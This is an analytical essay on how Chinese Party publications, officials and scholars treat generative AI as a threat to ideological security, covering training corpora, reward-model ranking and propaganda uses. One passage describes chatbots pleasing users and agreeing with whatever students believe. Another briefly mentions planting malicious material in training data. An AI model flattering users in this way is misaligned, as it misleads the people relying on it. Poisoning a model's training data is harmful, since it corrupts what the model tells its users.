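# Generative AI as an ideological security risk in Qiushi and Study Times commentary

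## What has Study Times said about generative AI and ideology?

Study Times (学习时报) is the newspaper of the Central Party School in Beijing, where the Chinese Communist Party trains its senior officials. It comes out several times a week, and much of it consists of signed articles in which officials and Party scholars explain the current line to other officials. These articles carry less weight than a directive or an editorial in the paper's own name. Still, each is a public statement by someone with a career in the system, approved by editors who know what the leadership wants to read.

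A short search found two Study Times articles on ideology and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). Li Chunyan wrote one, probably in the first days of 2024, and it is available in English only through a newspaper report. The other, by Zhao Weidong, ran on page one on November 28, 2025, and the newsletter Sinocism translated it. Both writers worry about AI's effect on the Party's ability to shape what people think. But they locate the problem differently, so Li wants more careful editors, while Zhao wants different training data.

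### Li Chunyan and the propaganda uses of ChatGPT

The account of Li's article comes from Jane Cai's report in the South China Morning Post, *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. Cai writes that the commentary came out "on Friday" but gives no date. The report's serial number on the Post's website suggests early January 2024, and an archived copy existed by May of that year, so early January is only a reasonable guess. Cai doesn't give Li's position or a page number for the article, which makes it hard to know how much standing Li had. The article carried a byline and the view is Li's, although the Post's headline attributes it to the newspaper.

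ChatGPT was then a little over a year old. Li expects AI-generated content to gain influence over public opinion and profoundly change international communication. Li therefore concludes that China's strength and its "discourse right", as the Post translates it, depend partly on understanding the technology behind ChatGPT and using it well. The Chinese term is almost certainly 话语权, which English writers more often translate as "discourse power", meaning the ability to set the terms in which people talk about events and countries, above all China.

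Li sees the danger in how people use AI, specifically foreign media, which Li says are good at leading international discourse and already use AI to do it. Li argues that China should be more vigilant towards them, and that Chinese media should learn the same tools, use them to target foreign audiences more precisely, and improve the country's image abroad. Li also expects ChatGPT-type applications to help Chinese communicators "recognise ideological issues", so the model would be used to flag political trouble in other people's text as well as to write. Both uses serve what the Party calls public opinion guidance (舆论导向), the practice of steering what people read and think by selecting and shaping information, which is much broader than deleting posts.

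The fault lies with the model itself only once in Cai's account, when Li tells editors and reporters to be ready to scrutinise their content more closely to make up for "AI-generated content value defects". The phrase is probably a stiff translation of a Chinese compound noun, and it evidently means that text from these tools can carry the wrong values. Cai does not report which values Li has in mind or how Li thinks they get in. Chinese newsrooms already put copy through several rounds of review before publication, and Li is asking them to do the same with AI-generated text.

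Cai reports that Li wants propaganda officials to pay more attention to what applications like ChatGPT produce, and to "be more cautious about censoring" it. The English phrase could mean either that they should censor less or that they should take more care when they censor. The Chinese wording would settle which is meant, but Cai does not quote it.

The second meaning is much more likely. Cai reports Li asking for more content scrutiny in the opening sentence and again in the line about value defects, so a plea for lighter censorship would be out of place between them. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China, so a propaganda official there had no stream of ChatGPT answers to censor, but might have received drafts that colleagues had made with such tools. The usual Chinese word for checking a draft before publication, *shenhe* (审核), can be translated as "review", "vetting" or "censorship".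 If Li used that word or a similar one, the phrase means that officials should vet AI-written text carefully. It would be a mistake to cite the article as evidence that someone at the Party School favoured looser censorship.

In a small test described in Cai's report, the Post put political questions to several Chinese-made chatbots, which avoided them or sent them for a security review. A chatbot that does this is safe from a censor's point of view but nearly useless for Li's purpose, because winning an argument with foreigners about China requires a tool that will write about Chinese politics at length and in the right spirit. Li's answer, as far as Cai reports it, is to let the tool write and have a person check the result.

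Cai reports nothing from Li about loss of control (失控), when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is weak evidence that Li's article doesn't discuss it, because Cai had room for only a handful of quotations and chose them for a story about China's image abroad.

### Zhao Weidong on page one

Zhao (2025) signs as the deputy head "in charge of daily work" of the Propaganda Department of the Party's Beijing municipal committee, which means he runs the department from day to day under its head. He is fairly senior, because Beijing has the rank of a province and is home to many of the country's AI firms, but as a municipal official he has no power to set national policy on AI.

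Zhao's article appeared on the same day that the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on governing the internet. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the session took place in the afternoon, so that day's newspaper had almost certainly gone to press before it began. Grey (2025), in *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, reverses the order, saying that Zhao's article came out shortly after the meeting and supplied the ideological framework for the leadership's plans. The error may come from Bishop (2025), in *Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance; Japan-China*, an issue of Sinocism. Bishop dates the article correctly but discusses it under the same heading as the session, and Grey quotes Zhao in the same English wording as Bishop.

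Zhao's article is a local official's account of how to carry out the agenda of the Fourth Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in October 2025. He credits the plenum with the goal of making China a "cultural powerhouse" by 2035 and with giving new prominence to the trend of information technology. He was not explaining a speech that Xi Jinping had just given.

Zhao spends most of the opening arguing that China must adapt quickly to generative AI. He begins with the history of printing, which moved from "lead and fire" (hot metal type) to "light and electricity" (phototypesetting) and then to data and networks. He presents generative AI as the next step and thinks it is rebuilding the way people make, consume and spread culture. If China adapts too slowly, he warns, its cultural work could lose its audience and have its foundations shaken. He adds that the technology is accelerating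 exponentially and that the window of opportunity is short. He concludes that even advancing slowly counts as retreat and that nobody should wait and see, whereas debates on AI safety usually treat exponential acceleration as a reason to worry about whether anyone can keep up with the systems.

He also writes that whether China seizes the chance AI offers is "a key factor" in whether its culture can win out internationally. He gives information technology in general a bigger role, describing it as the core force behind each country's cultural influence. Western culture, he writes, is spreading faster around the world through its lead in that technology, and this poses a real threat to China's cultural security.

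The term there is 文化安全 (cultural security), which is related to but distinct from ideological security (意识形态安全), the Party's term for keeping its official beliefs and its authority over them safe from rival ideas. In the English translation, Zhao predicts fiercer competition in "ideology, culture, and values", but the Chinese word translated as "ideology" is 思想 (thought), not the formal 意识形态. A search of the Chinese text for the official phrase would therefore miss these passages. They are still relevant because Zhao wants to protect the Party's leadership over culture, which he names as the condition for everything else. He insists that adopting the technology does not mean leaving it unmanaged, and that the task is to get the most out of it "in the cultural field" while preventing its harms there.

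Zhao gives two of those harms a label. The first is "algorithm supremacy" (算法至上), in Bishop's translation. The Chinese suffix means something like "above all", so the phrase describes the attitude of people who rank the algorithm above everything else. Zhao argues that as algorithms spread, content starts to follow them and people come under their control. This reinforces the "information cocoon", in which a feed shows users only more of what they already like, and helps false and harmful material spread. He holds that technology is a tool and a means, and that officials must give algorithms "value guidance" so that applications do not stray from the correct orientation. Good applications, in his view, spread the socialist core values (社会主义核心价值观, the official list of twelve values that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to uphold), promote "positive energy" and improve the public's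 taste.

Up to this point, Zhao's argument would apply equally to a short-video app in 2019. That year, according to Cai's report, Xi told Politburo members to harness algorithms with mainstream values, well before ChatGPT was released. Zhao then moves on to language models without marking the change. He writes that China must speed up the building of "autonomous and controllable mainstream corpora", train large models on them, and make sure that the core values run throughout.

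In that phrase, a corpus is a body of text for training a model. "Mainstream" (主流) in Party usage means officially approved rather than popular. "Autonomous" (自主) means owned by China and not dependent on foreigners, rather than able to act on its own. "Controllable" (可控) is a standard official adjective for acceptable technology, and it does not specify who controls the system or what kind of failure the control should prevent. Zhao is asking for a home-grown supply of politically sound training text. He describes the aim as guidance of values at the source and their "native implantation" (原生植入). Chinese engineers use the same word for "native" in "cloud-native", where it means built in from the start.

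Zhao's argument has a gap because he identifies a problem with feeds but proposes a solution for a different technology. An information cocoon comes from a system that ranks existing material and picks what to show. Training a language model on approved text changes what the model writes but doesn't affect that ranking. The proposal makes more sense if Zhao also believes that a model trained on the wrong text will write with the wrong values, which is close to what Li called value defects, but he does not state this belief explicitly in the passage.

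Zhao uses the other label, "Western supremacy" (西方至上), to criticise not the West but Chinese people, above all teenagers, who in his view idolise Western culture and look down on their own. He says blockchain, artificial intelligence and "intelligent voice" have helped Western products and values enter faster and less noticeably. In this passage he treats AI as one of several channels for foreign material and does not discuss whether a model might itself reflect a Western outlook. His remedies fit this view: stronger Chinese cultural products, "firewalls", new technology to screen out harmful information, and a firm block at the border on Western cultural "dross" (糟粕). The word comes from an old Party formula about keeping the essence of a culture and discarding the dross, and earlier in the article Zhao speaks well of exchange between civilisations. On paper, then, he wants sorting rather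 than a total ban, but he gives no criterion for the sorting.

The biggest change from Li's article to Zhao's is when the checking happens. Li has a person review what the tool has written, whereas Zhao wants the work done before the tool exists. One explanation is who built the models. Nobody in China could alter ChatGPT's training, so a Chinese editor could only inspect its output, but by late 2025 there were plenty of Chinese models whose training Chinese officials could influence. Scale probably matters too, because an editor can read a newspaper's copy, but no department can read every conversation that millions of people have with a chatbot.

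Zhao does not mention loss of control in his opening argument or in the two warnings that Bishop quotes. The closest he comes is a clause about people being "controlled by algorithms" (人被算法控制), which a keyword search could easily mistake for a reference to it. The clause describes people losing control of their own attention and opinions to a feed that somebody designed and could switch off, and nothing in it suggests a system that resists correction. Similarly, he says that technology is a tool as a rule for officials to keep in mind, and does not consider whether a sufficiently capable system might stop behaving like one.

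### Should Zhao's article worry foreign users of Chinese models?

Bishop reads Zhao's passage on corpora as a reason for US firms and regulators to be even more cautious about using Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He infers this from what Zhao wants to do within China. Zhao is concerned with Chinese audiences in these passages and does not mention open-source releases, exports or foreign customers in them.

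There is a good technical reason to take the inference seriously. A company can make a chatbot politically safe by putting a filter around it, but the filter stays on the company's servers and doesn't affect someone abroad who downloads the model and runs it on their own machine. Training changes the model's internal numbers (its weights), which are part of the download. So a propaganda official who prefers "native implantation" to filtering is asking for control that also reaches foreign users, whether he intends it or not. Bishop's warning would be much weaker if Zhao had asked only for better firewalls.

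But the article shows what Zhao wants to happen, and it is fairly weak evidence about any particular model. He writes that China must accelerate the building of these corpora, which suggests that they are unfinished. It is also unclear who has to act on his recommendation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used Chinese open models, are based in Hangzhou, outside the Beijing committee's jurisdiction. Even a company that did act on it would have to decide how much approved text to add to a training set that already contains an enormous amount of other text, and Zhao gives no figure.

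Zhao's article is a reason to expect slanted answers on political and cultural questions, but not to suspect hidden sabotage in code or a channel that sends data back to China, the worries that tend to dominate when American regulators discuss Chinese technology. A firm that wanted to act on Bishop's advice could start by testing the model on topics on which the Party has an official position. The article should probably not affect a firm's decision to use a tool that sorts invoices.

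Grey draws a much broader conclusion from the same lines, predicting a China where credit scores, job searches and recommendation feeds reward ideological conformity. The sentence Grey quotes from Zhao does not support that forecast. In it, Zhao asks for algorithms that spread approved values and good taste, and he does not mention credit or jobs.

### How far two articles can be taken

Study Times has published arguments that Chinese propagandists should use tools like ChatGPT, that the output of such tools can have faulty values, and that China should train models on approved text. The two articles cited here cannot show how common those arguments are or whether they have changed over time, because the paper printed hundreds of issues between Li's article and Zhao's. Li discussed editors and Zhao discussed corpora, but this difference may well reflect their subjects rather than a trend,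 since Li was writing about persuading foreigners and Zhao about culture at home.

The sample is also skewed because both articles surfaced only when someone writing in English considered them news. One appeared when ChatGPT was still new, and the other on the same day that the Politburo discussed the internet. Less newsworthy articles don't get covered in English. The search found nothing from Study Times on ideological work and DeepSeek, whose models caused a sensation in China in early 2025. A newspaper for Party officials is unlikely to have ignored the subject, so other articles very likely exist in Chinese.

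The two authors don't discuss losing control of AI, but this is weak evidence that worry about ideology has displaced worry about control. A propaganda official writing about culture has little reason to discuss whether people can shut down an advanced system. The omission would be stronger evidence in a Study Times article that surveyed the risks of AI as a whole and included ideology but not loss of control.

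## What have Qiushi and the leadership's speeches said?

Qiushi (求是, "seeking truth") is the twice-monthly journal of the Party's Central Committee and carries more authority than Study Times. An issue usually opens with a text by Xi Jinping, and much of the rest explains to officials how to read it. The same publisher puts out Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), a sister journal with less standing and more articles by academics. It also runs a website that reposts other outlets' work, so their articles can easily be mistaken for Qiushi's own. For example, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control. It is on Qiushi's website but comes from People's Daily.

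Writers in Qiushi and Red Flag Manuscripts sound less alarmed about generative AI and ideology than Zhao Weidong's article in Study Times would suggest. Qiushi's editors describe ideological struggle in dramatic terms, but they see the internet as the danger. Contributors to Red Flag Manuscripts worry about bias, privacy and chips. The minister of state security made the plainest official statement that generative AI threatens ideological security, but he published it in a different magazine. Ministers and heads of Party departments regularly write for Qiushi, so it may well have published a stronger article.

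### Xi from algorithms to generative AI

The official line goes back at least to January 2019, when the Politburo held a study session on merging traditional and online media. Qiushi printed Xi's speech from the session that March. He told officials to explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news, and to harness algorithms with mainstream values to better guide public opinion. Xi wants the Party's values to govern the algorithms behind feeds, which implies that something else, probably the platform's commercial interest, would otherwise govern them.

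But the sentence is mostly about using AI. The verb for "harness" is 驾驭, which Chinese speakers also use for driving a horse and cart. Xi used the image of a horse again in July 2026. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary for Qiushi's website, quotes him comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The comparison suggests that AI needs to be controlled but is also an asset worth keeping.

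Xi has said little about generative AI by name. *学习语｜让人工智能成为促进共同繁荣、维护共同安全的一个重要动力源* (2026), on the Party-building site Dangjian, collects eight of his remarks on AI and culture. In the earliest, from an October 2024 Politburo session on culture, he spoke of "generative AI and other new technologies" and asked officials to balance development with *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. He did not say what the danger was. None of the eight remarks contains the word "ideology".

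Xi's most interesting statement comes from his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of national cultures, and that "the common values of all humanity" should shape AI's own values. So he accepts that AI systems have values and that people can choose them, which is also the premise behind Zhao's call for politically sound training text. But he was speaking to foreigners, and he used the values he normally offers them instead of the socialist core values. He also presented the risk as one that every culture shares. A Chinese official could easily take this as a warning about American models, although Xi did not give one.

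*学习手记丨习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua overview of Xi's statements on AI since 2018, focuses on industry and technological competition. It cites an October 2018 Politburo session at which Xi called AI "strategic" in four different ways. The only list of problems it quotes, from a September 2018 letter, covers law, security, employment, ethics and government. Xinhua produced the overview to promote the Shanghai conference, so it had little reason to include more negative material.

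### The study session of November 28, 2025

On the day Zhao's article ran, the Politburo met to discuss the "online ecosystem", which means roughly everything that circulates on the Chinese internet and the businesses that carry it. A professor from the China University of Political Science and Law gave the lecture, and then Xi spoke. Xinhua published the official summary, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English.

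Most of the speech is about enforcement and supplying better content. Xi said that "online chaos" (网络乱象), a loose official term for bad behaviour and content online, pollutes the social atmosphere and harms the public. He told officials to "draw our swords" and cut off the businesses that profit from it. He was fairly upbeat about public opinion, crediting the Party with strengthening mainstream values and opinion online since 2012. He wanted this work to continue because "if a spring is crystal-clear, so is the stream that flows from it". Xi was talking about articles, videos and the state media that produce them, not the training data that Zhao had in mind when writing about guiding values "at the source".

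Xi also asked for online ideological and moral education tailored to particular groups. Feed algorithms and chatbots are obvious tools for this, although Xinhua's summary does not make the connection.

One paragraph near the end discusses AI, together with big data. In its preface to the translation, CSET concludes that the Party still worries about keeping control of online discourse, but that Xi appears to see AI as "more of an enabler for than a threat to" the Party's control over the Chinese internet.

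This reading is slightly stronger than CSET's translation suggests. In that translation, AI brings "new challenges" but also provides "supporting conditions". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, prints the Chinese text beside another translation in *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. In the Chinese, "new" describes the supporting conditions, not the challenges. Xi then tells officials to encourage the technology before he tells them to regulate it. In that paragraph he asks for defences in cybersecurity and data security and does not mention ideology.

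CSET is probably right about the direction of Xi's view. But the evidence is a single paragraph in a summary of a speech on another subject, and the judgement covers the Party's control of the internet, not its broader hold on power. That is too little to prove that Xi isn't worried about AI.

### What Qiushi printed a year later

Qiushi published the speech in issue 23 of 2026, dated December 1. Xinhua's *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地》* (2026) summarizes the printed text and includes some points that were not in the 2025 summary. Xi now says that the Party has effectively protected online ideological security. The sentence about AI bringing challenges and new support is the same, but two new instructions follow it, one to deal thoroughly with the abuse and misuse of technology and another to speed up work on core technologies.

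Either Xi said these things in 2025 and Xinhua left them out, or someone added them before publication. If Xinhua left them out, the summary that CSET used made the speech sound a little calmer than it was, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from what a summary omits. The extra passages hardly change the speech's balance, though. They add one more warning, one more push for development, and a mention of ideological security among the Party's achievements.

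*持续营造风清气正的网络生态* (2026), a companion article in the same issue by Qiushi's editorial department, has a very different tone. It takes up Xi's statement that online governance matters both for national development and security and for the interests of ordinary people. On security, it links online governance to ideological security and the security of the regime. It calls the internet the main battlefield and the very front line of ideological struggle, and says hostile forces are stepping up their infiltration of China there. As examples, it cites unrest in the Middle East and North Africa and street riots in Western countries, and says online agitation was behind them. Its remedy is for the Party to keep the initiative in ideological work online.

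That passage does not mention AI. The editors bring it up when they discuss the interests of ordinary people, reporting strong public complaints about AI "digital slop" (数字泔水, literally "digital swill") and distorted remakes of classic works. These come at the end of a list that includes fraud, doxxing and old people losing money to fake health advice. Deepfakes appear a little later, as a recent entry in a history of online nuisances that starts with spam. In these passages, the editors do not connect their alarm about ideology with their annoyance about AI.

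They also repeat an older line of Xi's, that the Party cannot stay in power for long if it cannot master the internet, and quote him on turning the internet, the "biggest variable" the Party faces, into its biggest gain. The editors claim that the situation in online ideology has already changed fundamentally for the better. A leadership that believes it has brought the internet under control might reasonably expect to do the same with generative AI.

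### Red Flag Manuscripts and the rest of Qiushi's output

*Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, by Li Shenglong, a professor of economics at the Central Party School, appeared in issue 12 of Red Flag Manuscripts in 2025 and is available in an unofficial English translation. The first of its three parts lists the risks of opaque algorithms, discrimination by models, leaks of personal data and uncertainty about who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong. A clause in the second part adds that technology could escape human control. Li's remedies are mostly legal and administrative, but they also include domestic chips and software to reduce dependence on foreigners.

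He never mentions ideological security. He uses the term "discourse power" for China's influence over international AI rules, and does not suggest that a chatbot might take it away. He lists "value alignment" alongside red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) among the technical tools the state should develop, but does not say which values he means. He mentions DeepSeek only to praise its models for helping to make city government more efficient.

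A year later the journal ran a feature by three scholars. In an opening note, the editors mention 价值失准, roughly "values going off target", as a risk of AI. The term is close to the "value defects" in Li Chunyan's Study Times article, but the first contributor, Yang Jianlei, does not pursue it. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang, a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, argues that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. He sees both the fear that machines will replace people and the faith that algorithms can solve everything as confusion that could lead the country into strategic mistakes. He worries about China's dependence on foreign training chips and on software frameworks that foreign companies dominate.

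Like Zhao in Study Times, Yang also wants China to build national datasets and industry corpora. But Yang calls the data "grain" for models, and he wants to help companies that are afraid to use the data they have or find it hard to use. A keyword search for 语料库 (corpus) would return both pieces, even though Zhao wants politically approved text and Yang mostly wants records from factories and hospitals.

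The second contributor, Wang Xiaowei, begins with people who confide in chatbots and hand their writing and thinking over to them. He asks how human beings can stay in charge of their own lives, and draws on Marx to argue that society should control machines and not let capital use them to dominate people. The argument is ideological, but the threat it describes is to human beings in general rather than to the Party's authority.

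Qiushi's other recent output on AI is similar. In July 2026, the website's commentator named biased algorithms, information cocoons and the misuse of data, and asked for ethics rules and risk assessments. In September, the site promoted Professor Chen Kaihua's Qiushi article with a video, *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026), about how AI is changing scientific research and how China might use it to overtake its rivals.

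These writers all follow Xi's lead. Li Shenglong builds his article around the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, and the commentator builds his around the Shanghai speech. Xi did not stress ideology in the remarks they quote, so their silence about it provides little independent evidence of what the Party thinks.

### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, is much blunter. His long article on AI appeared on September 13, 2026, in China Cyberspace (中国网信), the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public generative AI services. Caixin reported it that evening in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated the opening, in which Chen discusses eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, the first being that AI is a strategic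 industry China must develop.

The financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives the next part in Chinese, a list of six risks that begins with political security. Chen writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and pictures, and automated accounts posing as ordinary commenters. These let them mass-produce political rumours cheaply, stir up antagonism and wage "cognitive warfare", meaning operations aimed at how a population thinks. He concludes that this directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. The other five risks are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly over the technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare.

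In Chen's account, the threat comes from people who use AI as a tool. He introduces it by noting that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and processed more than 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Those figures don't really support his point, because a foreign agency can flood China with fake videos whether or not anyone in China uses a chatbot. They would fit much better with a worry that the models themselves influence their users, but he doesn't make that argument under this heading. When he discusses Chinese people using foreign AI products, under the heading of leaks, he worries about the sensitive data they send out and doesn't mention the ideas they might get from the answers.

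Foreign commentators have read the article as a sign of what the Party really fears. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that the Party worries most about AI's potential effect on its political control, while American AI executives talk about slowing development. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) draws a similar contrast and gives the example of a deepfake of Xi setting off social turmoil. The Pakistani newspaper does not clearly attribute that example to Chen, and JRJ's account of the first risk includes nothing like it, so it may be a journalist's illustration.

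Both give too much weight to the order of the list. Xi's national security doctrine makes political security the foundation of every other kind, so a minister of state security would be expected to put it first whatever the subject. Chen's description of the threat is better evidence, because he did not have to go into such detail.

His fifth risk is standard material without that detail. It covers amplified social bias, a crisis of user trust, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws and ethical principles that lag behind the technology. Li Shenglong's article makes the same points in the same order and, even in translation, in nearly the same words. Chen's drafters probably worked from that article or from a source common to both. Li Shenglong's article does not contain the warning about ideological security.

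In Cowhig's translation, Chen wants a system for preventing and controlling AI risks so that the technology can develop in a sound and orderly way, but he doesn't conclude that China should slow down. The News International reports that he wants tighter Party control and government oversight.

### Who sounds the alarm?

Academics are more alarmed than Xi, at least in print. The abstract of *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径*, from a provincial Party-school journal in 2025, lists five dangers, each starting with the character for "lose" (失). Official ideology could lose its voice, accuracy, place, credibility and effect, and the risks are supposedly hard to notice, contain, identify or predict. The abstract of *文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策*, from a South China Normal University journal, traces the ideological risks of text-to-video systems partly to their "technical genes". *"再塑造"与"高风险"* (Huang and Yao, 2024),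 in an intelligence-studies journal, concludes that generative AI makes ideological erosion harder to defend against and could have dangerous effects that are difficult to estimate.

This material shows how differently Xi and the scholars talk about AI, though it isn't evidence of what Qiushi or Study Times has printed. Xi typically pairs a challenge with an opportunity in one sentence, then calls for more work on both. The scholars also grant that AI has uses (faster delivery of ideological messages, in the Party-school abstract), but they write mainly about risk and often name it in their titles.

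A writer's job seems to predict how alarmed they sound better than their rank does. People who work on propaganda, intelligence or public opinion describe AI as a danger to ideology, while people who work on economics or computing describe other problems. Chen, a minister far senior to any of these professors, is more explicit about the threat than the Party-school economist or the computer scientist. Huang and Yao of Huaqiao University also sound the alarm, while Li Shenglong, who holds a second post there, does not. Xi is responsible for all of these areas, including growth and the competition with the United States, so he has reason to sound balanced. He also has a diplomatic reason, because in Shanghai he urged countries not to stretch the concept of national security in AI, and it would be awkward to combine that message with a warning that foreign chatbots are undermining the Party.

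Counting academic papers will therefore overestimate the Party's fear. Chinese universities have schools of Marxism whose staff study threats to ideology, and an article that found no threat would be hard to publish. Xi's public calm is also limited evidence, since he may speak more freely in private, and a serious political incident involving a chatbot could quickly change his tone.

The specialists' alarm can still shape policy because Xi's instructions are so general. An engineer can't work out what to do from "harness algorithms with mainstream values" or "deal with misuse", so somebody has to turn such phrases into rules. For online content, most of the officials who do this have careers that depend on preventing political embarrassment. They can decide what a chatbot may answer or which texts it is trained on. They are much less likely to persuade the leadership to build fewer chatbots,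 because Xi has been clear that he wants more AI in Chinese industry and daily life.

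## How is a language model supposed to weaken official ideology?

Zhao Weidong wants China to train its models on approved text, and Li Chunyan warns editors about value defects, but neither explains how readers would come to adopt a model's values. Scholars at Chinese universities, most of them in schools of Marxism and a few working on national security, explain this in academic journals rather than in Qiushi or Study Times. Their articles contain the reasoning that is assumed in short articles for officials.

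The usual account begins with a model's training and ends with the people who read its output. In *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理*, an article in a Chengdu administrative college's journal, Wang Qianyi (2024) describes the technical part as a risk that comes from data, grows in algorithms and spills out of models. To see what each step requires, suppose a student in Wuhan gets round the blocks on foreign websites and asks ChatGPT whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has any real power. The constitution defines the congress as the highest organ of state power, but foreign reporters often call it a rubber stamp.

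### The training text

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, so it tends to reproduce phrases and associations that are common there. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对*, an article in the academic journal 马克思主义研究 (Marxism studies), Yang Xiaotong (2025) argues that this collection leans heavily towards the West. Yang reports that 59.8% of the text on the internet is in English and 1.3% is in Chinese. Yang concludes that models produce markedly Western-centred output, and that Marxist ideology has too little "visibility" in existing collections to keep its authority. On this view, the student gets the phrase "rubber stamp" because it is very common in English-language journalism.

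Yang took the figures from a newspaper report on a white paper by Alibaba's research institute. They describe the internet, not any particular model's training set. Developers filter the text they collect, buy more, and can give some sources extra weight. A text's language also doesn't reliably indicate its political outlook. Xinhua publishes a great deal in English, and some of the harshest writing about the Party is in Chinese, from Taiwan and from emigrants. The answer to the student's question depends on the mix of texts about one legislature, and Chinese official sources surely make up far more than 1.3% of those. Yang may still be right about how ChatGPT describes China, but only tests of the model could show it.

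In *A Reshaped World?*, an article that CSIS published in translation, security scholars at Huaqiao University suggest that a country with a dominant position in international data could also deliberately give models a biased framework, by planting malicious material in the databases that developers use for training. That material would have to get past the developer's filters, whereas the imbalance Yang describes can arise without anyone intending it. More Chinese text would help with the imbalance but would do little against sabotage.

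### The people who rank the answers

After the first round of training, a company adjusts the model. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample dialogues and ranked the program's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. OpenAI then tuned the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If the people doing the ranking prefer an answer that opens with the rubber stamp to one that opens with the constitution, their preference will carry over into a very large number of conversations. *A Reshaped World?* concludes that whoever sets the algorithms and the output preferences holds discourse power, and argues that this kind of ideological penetration is harder to notice than anything in earlier contests between states.

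This is probably the soundest step in the argument, because companies do make such choices. Tian Shuhui's university-journal article *生成式人工智能时代网络公共话语空间治理的新态势* (2025) similarly traces the ideological character of these systems partly to algorithm design and data selection. But this step shows only that someone's preferences influence the systems. Whose preferences they are, and what views they favor, would need a further argument.

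Liu Weibing, an associate professor at Fudan University's School of Marxism, argues that engineers usually carry out the wishes of the company that pays them (*人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范*, published in Hohai University's journal, 2024). They don't own the means of production, and the company judges them by what they add to its capital. The purposes of capital therefore pass through the engineers into the choice of data, then the algorithm, and finally the model, which keeps reproducing those purposes.

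Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the student will get an answer hostile to the Party. A company that wants to make money has no obvious stake in the standing of the National People's Congress, and if it hoped to sell in China it would have a reason to be polite about the Congress. In his later paper, Liu lists consumerism and entertainment as the ideologies that profit-seeking algorithms produce. Those might well make people bored with official ideology, but that is different from persuading them that it is false. Liu attributes that persuasion to Western governments, which he says use technology and capital to influence the Chinese public covertly. He names no operation or model, and he doesn't show that the companies do what those governments want.

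Nearly all these writers also complain that the models are opaque. Liu Haijun and Zhao Mengyi (2024), in *ChatGPT的意识形态风险及应对策略*, list the algorithmic "black box" among the risks to ideological security, along with technological monopoly and information cocoons. Opacity makes a slant harder to find and to demonstrate, so it isn't evidence that the slant exists.

### The answer and its reader

The student now has a fluent paragraph with no author. Yang borrows the term "pseudo-neutrality" (伪中立性) to describe how readers take a machine's output for the result of a calculation and don't notice the values in it. A newspaper has a masthead and a known owner, so a reader can discount what it prints. *A Reshaped World?* adds that ChatGPT can't give a clear source for each thing it produces, and that the sources it does supply may mix real details with false citations.

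This step requires users to forget where the tool came from. A student who had to evade a state block to reach an American chatbot is unlikely to forget its origin, and may have wanted a foreign view. It would be hard to separate the chatbot's effect on such people from what they already believed. The argument is more plausible for someone who wants help with an essay on administrative law and absorbs the chatbot's description of the legislature in passing.

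A language model may weaken official ideology even without bias. If ChatGPT gives a perfectly balanced answer, with the constitutional position in one sentence and the critics in the next, the official account becomes one opinion among several, with its share of the answer set by a chatbot. That is already a loss for a Party that claims authority over the subject. Companies could remove every measurable slant from their models without solving this problem, which is one reason to doubt that evidence of neutrality would reassure a propaganda department.

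A single answer, slanted or balanced, probably changes very little, so the chain depends on people returning to the chatbot. The writers have better observations to support this step. Jiang and Zheng (2026), administrators in Peking University's Party apparatus, write in *基于AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* that students use chatbots as a "tree hole" (树洞), a place to whisper secrets, and as a mentor on how to live. They say chatbots gain this role by pleasing users and making up for missing human company, although the models rely on masses of internet data that nobody has strictly verified. According to the abstract of *ChatGPT在高校思想政治教育中的价值、风险与应对*, heavy reliance on ChatGPT also weakens students' creative and critical thinking, and the United States and other Western countries might use it to spread hostile propaganda and carry out ideological infiltration among students.

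Jiang and Zheng's leading example, however, is DeepSeek. A student who confides in a Chinese model every night depends on a product that Chinese regulators can control, so dependence alone doesn't give foreigners any influence. Chatbots' habit of pleasing the user also weakens the rest of the argument. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear will tend to agree with both patriotic and disaffected students about the National People's Congress. It would harden existing opinions, which might worry the Party for other reasons, but it would be bad at converting students to new ones.

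*A Reshaped World?* predicts that the persuasion will be tailored to its audience. Conversations with a model reveal how users speak, what interests them and even who they are. A state with access to records of these conversations, such as the student's question about the legislature, could profile whole groups and replace "indiscriminate delivery" with propaganda in a style that each group already likes. This is feasible in principle, but the company would have to hand over its records or lose control of them, and tailored messages would have to persuade much better than ordinary ones. The article gives no evidence on either point.

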